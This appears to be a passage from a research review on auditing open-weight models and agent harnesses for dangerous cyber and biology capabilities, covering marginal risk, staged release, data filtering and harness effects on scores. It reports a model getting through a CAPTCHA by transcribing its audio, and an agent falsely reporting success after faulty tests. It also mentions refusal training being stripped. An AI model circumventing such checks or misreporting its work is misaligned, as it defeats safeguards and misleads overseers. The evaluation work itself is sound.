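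Wallace and colleagues relied heavily on this reasoning. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model they tested, but they had not given the others the same training or tools. The comparison therefore probably overstates what gpt-oss added, which makes it a cautious basis for the release decision. The study also did not measure how dangerous the existing open models could become with the same training and tools.

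The choice of baseline can easily determine whether an open model appears to add risk. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as a stand-in for what an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. But a closed model's provider can notice such behaviour and close the account, whereas nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy. An open model that is only as capable as a closed one therefore still adds some risk.

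A more serious objection to marginal-risk analysis is that small increments accumulate. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the best open model's score on a hacking test by three points. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and correctly reports a small difference, but the score rises by thirty points in total, even though no single decision to release looked dangerous.

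Defenders of the method can reply that a developer cannot take back other companies' releases, so the marginal effect is still the right measure of what its own decision will change. They can add a second check against a level of danger that does not rise with competitors' releases. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

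This answers most of the objection, but the two checks can still conflict. If an equally dangerous model is already public, the developer should hold back its own model under the fixed limit, but the marginal comparison implies that doing so would achieve little. An auditor cannot settle that for the developer, but can report both comparisons and include an older baseline, such as the best open model from a year earlier, so that a gradual rise is visible.

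### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models is the most common yardstick for marginal risk. Zhang cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models lag by six months to a year, a figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated. A single lag for general ability can hide large differences between tasks, however, and GLM-5.3 is a good example. Z.AI reported these results beside those of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

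| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in 2 hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| The same in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

CyberGym, in the first row, no longer separates the models well, since all eight in Z.AI's full comparison scored between 77% and 85%. The open model GLM-5.3 has caught up on that test, but it is well behind in the other rows, which require the model to build a working attack. In six hours it completed a little over half as many tasks as Fable 5. Those rows are more relevant to a threat model in which an unskilled attacker needs the agent to do everything. A skilled attacker who can write the attack might need help only with finding the flaw.

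Z.AI produced these figures itself, and Baptista and Chen, who covered the announcement for Reuters on 14 August 2026, noted that nobody had independently verified them. They also attributed the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, whereas Z.AI's page labels those scores as Fable 5 "with fallback". Safeguards may lower a model's score on hacking tasks without lowering its ability, so if Z.AI's label is right, the true gap could be wider than the table shows.

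The time limits on ExploitGym also need careful interpretation, as noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian website, points out. Z.AI calculated the time from each model's typical speed rather than measuring it by the clock, taking 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, a rival open model. At those speeds, two hours of continuous output would come to about 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 288,000 for Kimi K3. The method is defensible because an attacker in a hurry benefits from a faster model, but it measures speed and ability together. Z.AI also ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and a different harness might have changed the scores.

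These scores are all for GLM-5.3 as Z.AI trained it. Attackers can fine-tune the open model for hacking but have far less scope to fine-tune a closed one, so the gap between open and closed models as attackers could use them may be smaller than the gap between their published scores. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks, which Tse and colleagues cite. An auditor should start there before relying on Z.AI's table, because the institute is independent and Z.AI has a product to promote.

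### Lower thresholds and the staged release of GLM-5.3

A developer still has to decide how much ability is too much to publish. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The provider of a closed model keeps controls after release that reduce some of the danger. An open model lacks those controls and is exposed to all four tiers of attacker at once, so its developer needs a larger safety margin.

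They do not say how much larger. Under their framework, developers weigh the setting in which people will use the model, the possible attackers and the model's capabilities against society's ability to withstand the harm, then make an overall judgement. It is sensible to include society's ability to withstand harm, because the same hacking ability does less damage where organisations repair their software quickly. But without numbers, two auditors could follow the framework faithfully and disagree about the same model. The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That exclusion is harder to accept for autonomous agents that run on weights nobody can withdraw.

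The judgement places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable even after others remove the model's safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or running the model on its own servers while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot recall it, and the rest of society has to deal with the consequences.

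The framework is in tension with another of its own recommendations, that models well below the closed frontier need only lighter evaluation. As the frontier rises, models can be more capable and still count as "well below" it. GLM-5.3 was far behind the best closed models at building attacks, but Z.AI still considered it risky enough to delay.

Tse and colleagues use that delay as their example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening safeguards. Until then, selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings. Z.AI told Reuters it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. According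 to noze, the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early.

Most of those protections work only while Z.AI runs the model. The screening, monitoring and identity checks don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. The refusal training comes with the weights, but Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusal training. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model after publication.

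The eleven days may still have been useful, because security partners could use the model to look for flaws before attackers had it. Z.AI claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of cyberattacks. A delay does not reduce what the weights can do once they are released. A staged release therefore suits a model that is dangerous mainly because defenders are unprepared for it, but is a poor answer if the evaluators fear what others could train it to do.

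The evaluation's findings are also unclear. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the full weights only once its safety evaluations were complete, but they cite Z.AI's statement of 14 August, which was made before the evaluations had finished. Z.AI's page for the model gives detailed cyber scores but no results from the safety assessments. Z.AI also helped to write the framework that presents its release as an example. In the Reuters report, the expert who praised the delay as a sign of more sophisticated risk management works for Concordia AI, the other organisation behind the framework. None of this means that the evaluation was poor, but an auditor would need to see the tests, the results and the criteria for going ahead before crediting Z.AI with more than the delay.

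### Filtering the training data

Because other safeguards are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering out texts on hazardous subjects, such as how to work with certain pathogens, before training. An attacker then has to teach the model that knowledge from scratch. Tse and colleagues review several recent studies and conclude that filtering is one of the most durable defences available. In those studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards, and they performed just as well on unrelated tasks. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model often only hide it, and researchers have undone some of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

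OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology but found little difference. The studies that Tse and colleagues cite may still be right, since halving the amount of biology text is much milder than removing the dangerous texts. But an auditor should not accept "we filtered the data" as evidence of safety without knowing what the developer removed and what the model can still do.

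Filtering is also likely to work better for some dangers than for others. A biological threat depends partly on specialised facts, which a developer can try to identify and remove. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Z.AI says that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew as it scaled up the model's general training. It is hard to see how a developer could filter out those skills and still sell a good programming model. Even in biology, researchers have not established which training texts produce which abilities, according to Tse and colleagues.

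Filtering has a further limit for agents. It controls what the model knows, but it does not stop the model from using information supplied later. An agent with a browser can look up the missing facts, and a skill can contain them in plain English. The gpt-oss study suggests that this matters in practice, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. An auditor who tests a filtered model without internet access may therefore get a reassuring score that does not apply to the parent's agent, which can use the internet. The auditor should test the model both alone and with a browser and relevant documents, and report the difference.

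## Measuring what the harness and tools add

The same weights can score very differently depending on the software that runs them. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 63 difficult command-line tasks. It solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and only 19 in another harness, PI. An auditor who had tested the model only in PI would have badly underestimated it. To judge an assembled agent, an auditor needs to know how much the harness and skills add to its score, and whether they would add as much to another model's.

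### How a harness changes a score

Part of the difference comes from how harnesses handle errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe two attempts by the open-weight model Kimi K3 to move a text box in an image. Both times, Kimi started an image editor with a script that never closed it, so the command hung. PI has no default time limit for commands, so the attempt in that harness stalled until the task's 40-minute deadline. A third harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout to the model. Kimi then identified its mistake, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it and finished in 11 minutes. The failure in PI therefore doesn't show that Kimi cannot recover from such a mistake.

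The stopping rule and the tool interface also affect scores. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi kept sending file-edit requests without the required content. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. openJiuwen also lets a model continue after it reaches the response length limit, whereas PI ends the run. Of the 100 runs that openJiuwen continued this way, 48 scored above zero.

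Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested components of a harness one at a time. They started with a harness that offered little more than a command line, and asked two models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to recreate 200 programs from scratch. Adding four tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised their scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points respectively. Compressing the context, by shortening or summarising the earlier part of a long run, lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The compressed runs used less than half as many input tokens, but the models probably lost details of the requirements they needed later.

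The evidence on verification is mixed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, built a harness for small models that counts a task as finished only when the output files pass its checks. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the average score across 18 tasks by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the same researchers switched off all six checks at four model sizes and found no clear effect on the score at any size. Reminding a model to check its work may help even less. openJiuwen gave Kimi such a reminder on 54 of the 63 command-line tasks, and the reminder did not decide the outcome in any of the runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues compared closely. On one task, Kimi repeated its own faulty test for seven more turns and again reported success.

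### Locked harnesses and grids

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked-harness design, the auditor runs every model in one specified harness. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. In a grid design, the auditor runs several models in each of several harnesses, with the same tasks, computing environment and scoring. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses.

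A locked design needs fewer runs than a grid, and it suits an auditor who wants to know which model makes OpenClaw most capable. The auditor needs a grid to find out whether a result from OpenClaw would also hold in another harness. Separating the model from the harness is useful for the family's agent because the parent can swap either part in an evening, and someone then has to work out which findings still hold. The separation is arguably artificial for a finished product, since people only ever use a model and a harness together.

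The results of a grid can be split into three parts. Model variance measures how far the models' average scores differ from one another, and harness variance does the same for the harnesses. The rest is interaction, which is present when a harness helps some models more than others:

total variance = model variance + harness variance + interaction

Zhang and colleagues quote four scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests models in more than one harness. The scores are for two 2025 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repair tasks. SWE-Agent is a harness for software work, and HAL Generalist is a general-purpose one.

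| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The models' averages are each 11 points from the overall average of 40, so the model variance is 11² = 121. The harnesses' averages are each 17 points away, so the harness variance is 17² = 289. The interaction is the part of each score that remains after adding the model and harness effects to the overall average. For Claude in SWE-Agent, that sum is 40 + 11 + 17 = 68, which equals the score, and the other three cells match as well. The interaction variance is therefore 0, the total variance is 410, and the harness accounts for 289/410, or 70%, of the total.

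These four cells are weak evidence. The test set has only 50 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 14 points either way. The interaction is even less certain because it depends on all four scores. Both models lost exactly 34 points when they moved to the general harness, but if the cells were independent, the true losses could differ by up to about 25 points. The choice of cells matters even more. Comparing a specialised harness with a general one on the kind of task the specialised harness was built for is likely to make harnesses look important, and adding a much weaker model would make models look important.

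Other grids show how much the choice matters. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard in three harnesses, ranging from a bare loop to one with self-checks and the ability to undo mistakes. They ran each combination twice on 100 software repair tasks. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The table applies the calculation above to this grid and to the command-line scores that Li, Zhou and colleagues published, with percentages rounded.

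| Models | Harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Medium | SWE-Agent, HAL Generalist | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | Minimal, improved, full | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI, openJiuwen | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra | OpenHands, PI | 22% | 11% | 66% |

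The second and third rows show nearly opposite results. In the second, the researchers had picked similar models and deliberately unequal harnesses. In the third, the harnesses were all working systems of the kind people use, and the models ranged from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averaged 7%, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 54%. The last row uses four of the third row's twenty scores and gives a completely different result. Zhang and colleagues claim that harnesses often matter more than models, but only for long tasks and models of similar ability. Outside those limits, and arguably within them, an auditor learns very little from a statement like "the harness accounts for 70%". Reporting how many points each harness added for each model is more useful.

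### Evidence that the harness matters a great deal

Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on the newest models. They paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and also tested Claude and GPT-6 Astra in their developers' own harnesses, for 66 configurations in all. On the command-line tasks, Claude beat GPT-6 Astra 36 to 31 in OpenHands but lost 38 to 19 in PI. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

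The researchers counted only one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. The 24-task swing between the two harnesses is much harder to attribute to luck, even though they are the most extreme pair in the grid. No harness was a safe default. For four of the five models, the best harness changed from one set of tasks to another, and GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in OpenAI's own harness. Spending more did not reliably raise scores. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower.

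In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions before testing three harnesses with five models. He used 139 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web browsing and reading files, and allowed three attempts at each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the harness, but on these questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness.

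The 28-point gap probably overstates the harness's effect. It excludes the many Claude runs that a software fault interrupted, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools. For GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, the gap was only about 6 points.

### Evidence that the effect is small or shrinking

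Other results suggest that a complex harness adds less to a better model. Hu and colleagues compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of software repair tasks. OpenHands beat a much simpler harness by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the drop. The gain equalled about 29% of the tasks the older model failed with the simpler harness, and 16% of those the newer one failed. In the researchers' own tests on 300 repair tasks, the advantage of a complex harness fell from 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with a newer one.

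The pattern did not hold on the more open-ended tasks in the same study, such as building a whole program from scratch, where only the stronger models could make good use of the complex harness. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, better models' scores varied less between harnesses on a lenient measure of success, but there was almost no such relationship when only full marks counted.

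Very small models may depend on the harness to produce anything at all. Wang and Huang ran models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses and found that 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files. The rate ranged from 6% in their own harness to 69% in the worst. They have an interest in their own harness doing well, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of harness has a small effect. The study tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, each with a time limit of between 2 and 12 hours. GPT-5.5 and Kimi each ran in Claude Code, their own developer's harness and the open-source OpenCode. Claude ran only in Claude Code, which is its own developer's harness, and OpenCode. Each model had three attempts per task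 in each harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average of a model's best attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the average of all its attempts differed by up to 0.055. The models stayed in the same order throughout.

### What could reconcile these results

The choice of models and harnesses explains some of the disagreement, as the variance calculations show. Li, Yang and colleagues compared four mature programming harnesses, which probably differ less from each other than a bare loop does from a full system.

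Repeated attempts probably also reduce the difference between harnesses. If a model succeeds 60% of the time in one harness and 80% in another, the gap is 20 points on a single attempt. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 94% in the first harness and 99% in the second, a gap of less than 6 points. A harness that mainly makes a model more reliable will therefore make a large difference on single attempts but a small one when only the best attempt counts. This would fit the AI research study, where the differences were larger for the average than for the best attempt. Repeated attempts would not help in cases like Kimi's in OpenHands if the model fails in the same way every time.

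Feedback from the task is another likely factor, and the harness may matter more when there is less of it. The AI research tasks gave agents a score to improve on, so an agent could discover that something had gone wrong whatever harness it used. In the command-line tasks, agents never saw the criteria for success and had to invent their own tests. None of these studies tested the effect of feedback directly, but it would be easy to test by running the same grid several times with and without feedback.

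An auditor should base the number of attempts on the threat model. The choice between two good harnesses may hardly matter to an attacker who can retry hundreds of times, but it could determine whether an attacker with only one attempt succeeds.

### What skills and memory add

*SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks, using skills that people had picked to suit each task. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average score by 16.6 points but lowered scores on 13 tasks, as quoted in *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Skills that the models wrote themselves were not an adequate substitute. The gain from the skills people picked varied widely between subject areas, so the average is a poor guide to what a hacking skill would add.

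Skills seem to help less in software projects. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, where skills brought limited gains and some did harm because their instructions conflicted with the project.

Skills can also change how models compare. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), which covers 100 physical tasks, skills raised the success rate by 52 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 for Claude Opus 5 and 19 for Kimi K3. With skills, all three succeeded on 62% to 64% of tasks. These figures imply that without skills, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only about 11% and the other two on about 43%. A test without skills would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look by far the least capable of the three.

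Most of this evidence comes from agents that were given the right skill. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent in ordinary use has to notice that one of its installed skills applies, choose it over similar ones and then follow it. Choosing gets harder as the collection grows. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a small text-matching model ranked the right skill first 70.5% of the time in a pool of 5 similar skills and 53.4% of the time in a pool of 100. It did so 84.1% of the time when the other skills in the pool of 100 were random.

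Dong and colleagues therefore plan to test each agent with no skills, with hand-picked skills and with a whole library to choose from. They had no results when they published the design. They regard the hand-picked condition as an upper limit that ordinary use will not reach. That is sensible for the parent, who may have a dozen half-forgotten skills installed. But an attacker can read ClawHub's listings and install exactly the right skill, so an auditor worried about attackers should treat the hand-picked condition as the realistic one.

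Memory can have a similar effect. Li, Yang and colleagues had models write down lessons from one AI research task and then use them on others. Over 19 tasks, the lessons raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. In the same study, switching between existing harnesses changed a model's average by at most 0.055. Dong and colleagues plan to test every skill condition with memory off and on, so that they don't attribute an improvement to a skill when it came from remembering an earlier attempt.

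### Whether safety results shift too

A harness could also change how easily outsiders can attack an agent, or how often the agent breaks rules. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested the security of eight open-weight models in OpenClaw and two similar open-source harnesses, Hermes and NanoClaw. The average scores across models were nearly the same in the three harnesses (51.8, 50.4 and 52.3), but individual models' scores shifted by up to 15 points. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) also reports that risks depend on the combination of model and harness. It tested the model Kimi K2.5 in both OpenClaw and a variant called KimiClaw, and found clearly different risks.

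Gringras (2026) seems to contradict this. According to Starace, Gringras collected 62,808 results from six leading models, each in four set-ups, and found that the harness had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. Format can matter a good deal, for instance if one harness lets the model pick from a list of answers and another makes it write its own. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, adds that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's data. Two of the three harnesses were equivalent to using the model directly, while the third, which splits a task into pieces and combines the answers, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points.

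The two sets of findings are more compatible than they look. The 0.5% is a share of all the variation in the data, including the large differences between safety benchmarks, so it can be tiny even when some models' results change noticeably. Gringras and *AgentCanary* both found large effects for particular models. Gringras's benchmarks also consisted of questions and answers, so the models had no files to delete or passwords to leak, and the harness had far fewer ways to affect the outcome.

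In his own experiment, Huyut put four open-weight models in charge of a simulated bank, with five harnesses and 156 customer cases, and counted how often their actions followed the bank's rules. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the harness. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four (93.6%) when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but the least compliant (82.1%) when it had to search for the rules instead of being given them. Another model's compliance barely changed between harnesses. The evidence that harnesses affected models differently is suggestive but not conclusive, because the statistical test fell just short of the usual standard (*p* = 0.07).

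Sometimes a single sentence from the harness is enough to reveal a capability. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a web task in which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses the model stopped and asked the user to solve it, and in two of them the run ended there. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue, and did so twice. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle and got through. An evaluator using only the other two harnesses would have recorded a request for help and missed this capability.

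### What a model-only test misses

Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that solved half of the 63 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 would fall below that threshold in PI, where it solved 30%, and above it in OpenHands, where it solved 57%. A test in one harness, or with no tools at all, can therefore put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, even if the evaluators ran it correctly. It can also miss knowledge that a skill or a web page would supply, and actions that the model takes only when the harness prompts it to continue.

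A model-only test is still good at finding abilities that no harness can provide. In Huyut's bank, the models often failed, in all five harnesses, to work out whether a customer was within a 14-day limit. The reviewer did not help, probably because it was the same model and made the same error. When a model fails in the same way in several quite different harnesses, the auditor has better grounds for thinking it lacks the ability. Even so, a skill with a small program for counting days might fix this particular failure.

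An auditor of the parent's agent should therefore test the model in OpenClaw and in at least one very different harness, with and without the skills most relevant to the threat model. The auditor should report every score and the number of attempts behind it. An attacker can choose the set-up that scored highest, so for misuse the auditor should give the most weight to the highest score that holds up in repeated tests, which an average over harnesses would hide.

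## Choosing configurations and reasoning about those left untested

Testing a model in two harnesses, with and without a few relevant skills, covers only a handful of the agents people could build from the same parts. If the parent's agent has 20 optional skills, each on or off, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations for one model in one harness. With ten two-hour attempts at each, as in the audit record above, one computer would need about 2,400 years to test them all. Twenty is also a small selection of the skills available, since those listed on ClawHub in mid-July 2026 could form 2.3 billion different pairs.

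Software testers often reduce such numbers by covering every pair of options instead of every combination. Eight well-chosen configurations can cover each pair of the 20 skills in all four states (both on, both off, or either one on alone). If an ability depends on two particular skills and the others do not interfere, at least one of the eight should reveal it. However, all eight could miss an ability that needs three skills together, and somebody still has to choose the 20 skills.

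### Three ways to choose

Which configurations an auditor should test depends on the claim the audit is meant to support.

| What the auditor tests | What the results can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The configurations people use most, or a random sample weighted by use | What ordinary installations can do, and how common an ability is | What a rare or purpose-built agent can do |
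| The strongest configuration an expert team can build | That the parts allow at least this much ability | How many people could build it, or already have |
| A configuration that a given attacker could assemble | What someone with that money, skill and time could do | What a better-equipped attacker could do |

To find out whether ordinary installations had become dangerous, the OpenClaw foundation would first have to learn which configurations are common, then test them. ClawHub's download counts show which skills are popular. Model companies and inference hosts could count the requests that come from OpenClaw and, if willing, share the totals. But these figures cover each component separately, and the auditor needs to know which components are used together. If 10% of installations have one skill and 10% have another, the share with both could be anything from zero to 10%.

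To learn which combinations of parts and settings people use, the auditor could ask a random selection of users to run a small program that lists what they have installed and how it is set up, without copying personal files. Some would refuse, and those who agreed would probably be more careful than average. People who had built an agent for crime would be unlikely to volunteer. The auditor should also define "use", because an agent that runs all day and one that its owner has forgotten each count as one installation.

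To find out how capable an agent could be, the auditor needs an expert team. The team starts with a strong model and a harness that suits it, adds hand-picked skills, keeps the changes that raise the score, and stops when its budget runs out. The auditor should report that budget, because effort varies considerably even within one organisation. Starace notes that in its study of the length of tasks agents can complete, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the rest. METR treats the resulting figures as lower bounds.

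Luck can also inflate the best score among many configurations. Suppose a team tries 20 configurations ten times each, and every one has a true success rate of 30%. There is a 62% chance that at least one will succeed six or more times, and the team would then report a rate of 60% or higher for an agent that is no better than the others. The team can correct for this by running the best-scoring configuration again on fresh tasks and reporting only the second score.

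The six attributes Zhang proposes for describing an attacker can also determine what goes into a configuration. Money limits the size of the model the attacker can run, technical ability determines whether they can rewrite the harness, and subject knowledge affects whether they would recognise a useful skill. A novice with a few hundred dollars and a month to spare could probably combine a rented open-weight model, an unmodified copy of OpenClaw and whatever skills they found by searching ClawHub. A test of that agent supports claims about what such a novice could do only until an expert uploads a stronger set-up that anyone can install.

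For misuse, it makes sense to start with the expert team. If its best agent falls far short of the threshold, the auditor has less reason to test what a novice could assemble. If the agent crosses the threshold, the attacker-based test becomes urgent, because it indicates how many people could build such an agent.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose there are 500,000 installations in use. The auditor draws 60 of them at random, so that popular configurations are more likely to appear, and tests a copy of each. None crosses the capability threshold. If a share *q* of all installations would cross it, the chance that 60 random draws all miss them is (1 − *q*)^60. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

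*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of installations would cross the threshold, which still allows for about 25,000 dangerous installations. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean results, so lowering it to 0.1%, or 500 installations, would take about 3,000 clean results.

The calculation assumes that the test detects every capable agent. If it detects only 80% of the agents that could cross the threshold, the upper bound rises to about 6%, or roughly 30,000 installations.

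The sample will usually miss rare configurations. One that accounts for 0.1% of use runs on 500 of these installations, but there is a 94% chance (0.999^60) that none of the 60 draws includes it.

Neither figure limits how capable the strongest configuration could be. The 5% bound covers how many installations cross the threshold, not how far they exceed it, and the most capable agent may well be one the auditor did not sample. It may also not exist yet. An attacker chooses parts for a purpose, so a sample of the agents that families and small businesses run today cannot rule out what someone will assemble next week. A statistical bound on ordinary use helps estimate accidents or the effect of a faulty update, but it offers almost no reassurance about a determined attacker.

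If one of the 60 had crossed the threshold, the auditor would know that such installations exist but would have only a vague idea of how many. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.04% to 8.9%, or from about 200 installations to 45,000.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

As with a single model, one genuine success proves that an agent has an ability, but a failure does not prove that it lacks one, and each failure is evidence about only one configuration. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An outside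 auditor facing a million combinations of skills is in a worse position than Anthropic, which had full control of the model and could test it as much as it liked.

Failures still provide some evidence about what untested configurations can't do, and an auditor can design tests to make that evidence stronger. One approach is to give the agent more help than a realistic user could, such as every relevant tool, a very large budget and written solutions to the steps that a skill might explain. If the agent still fails because it loses track of a long task, a better skill for one of those steps probably won't help, and the auditor can cautiously extend the finding to configurations with less help.

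This reasoning assumes that extra help never makes an agent perform worse, but hand-picked skills lowered some of the scores in SkillsBench. The auditor should therefore also test a few versions of the same agent with less added material, in case the additions lowered its performance.

Where the agent failed also matters. An agent that stopped one command short of the secret file may need only a small change to succeed, whereas one that never got past the first machine probably needs a better model. A useful negative finding might therefore read: "A team of three spent six weeks on twelve configurations, and none got past the second of five machines." Readers can judge how reassuring that is, but the same tests could not support the much broader claim that "OpenClaw cannot break into networks".

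### Leaving a margin for later improvement

A configuration that falls below the threshold today may cross it in six months because somebody has written a better harness or skill for it. Careful evaluators therefore leave a safety margin, acting before a score reaches the threshold. This margin should depend on how much agents tend to improve after the model's release.

A better harness can raise a model's score substantially. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in a deliberately simple harness. The best public harness known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Some of that gain came from extra computation and prompts written for the benchmark, so a general-purpose agent might have gained less.

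Another way to measure such gains is by how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. One of its examples is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. The study estimates a gain of more than 20 times on some tasks by comparing Toolformer with GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computation. There was no significant gain on translation, even though Toolformer could use a translation system.

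An auditor who wants a margin that will last six months can reasonably collect past cases in which people improved an agent without changing its model, on tasks similar to those in the audit, and note how much the score rose within six months. The auditor then subtracts one of the larger gains from the threshold, since a margin based on the average gain would be too small about half the time.

The last step works better in odds than in percentage points. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the Claude example, they rose from 0.33/0.67 to 0.622/0.378, a factor of about 3.3. If the capability threshold is a 50% success rate, where the odds are 1, dividing by 3.3 gives odds of 0.3, or a success rate of 23%. This is the warning level, because an agent that scores above it today could cross the threshold after an improvement of the same size. For a threshold of 20%,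 the warning level would be 7%. Subtracting 29 percentage points instead would put it below zero, which every agent would exceed.

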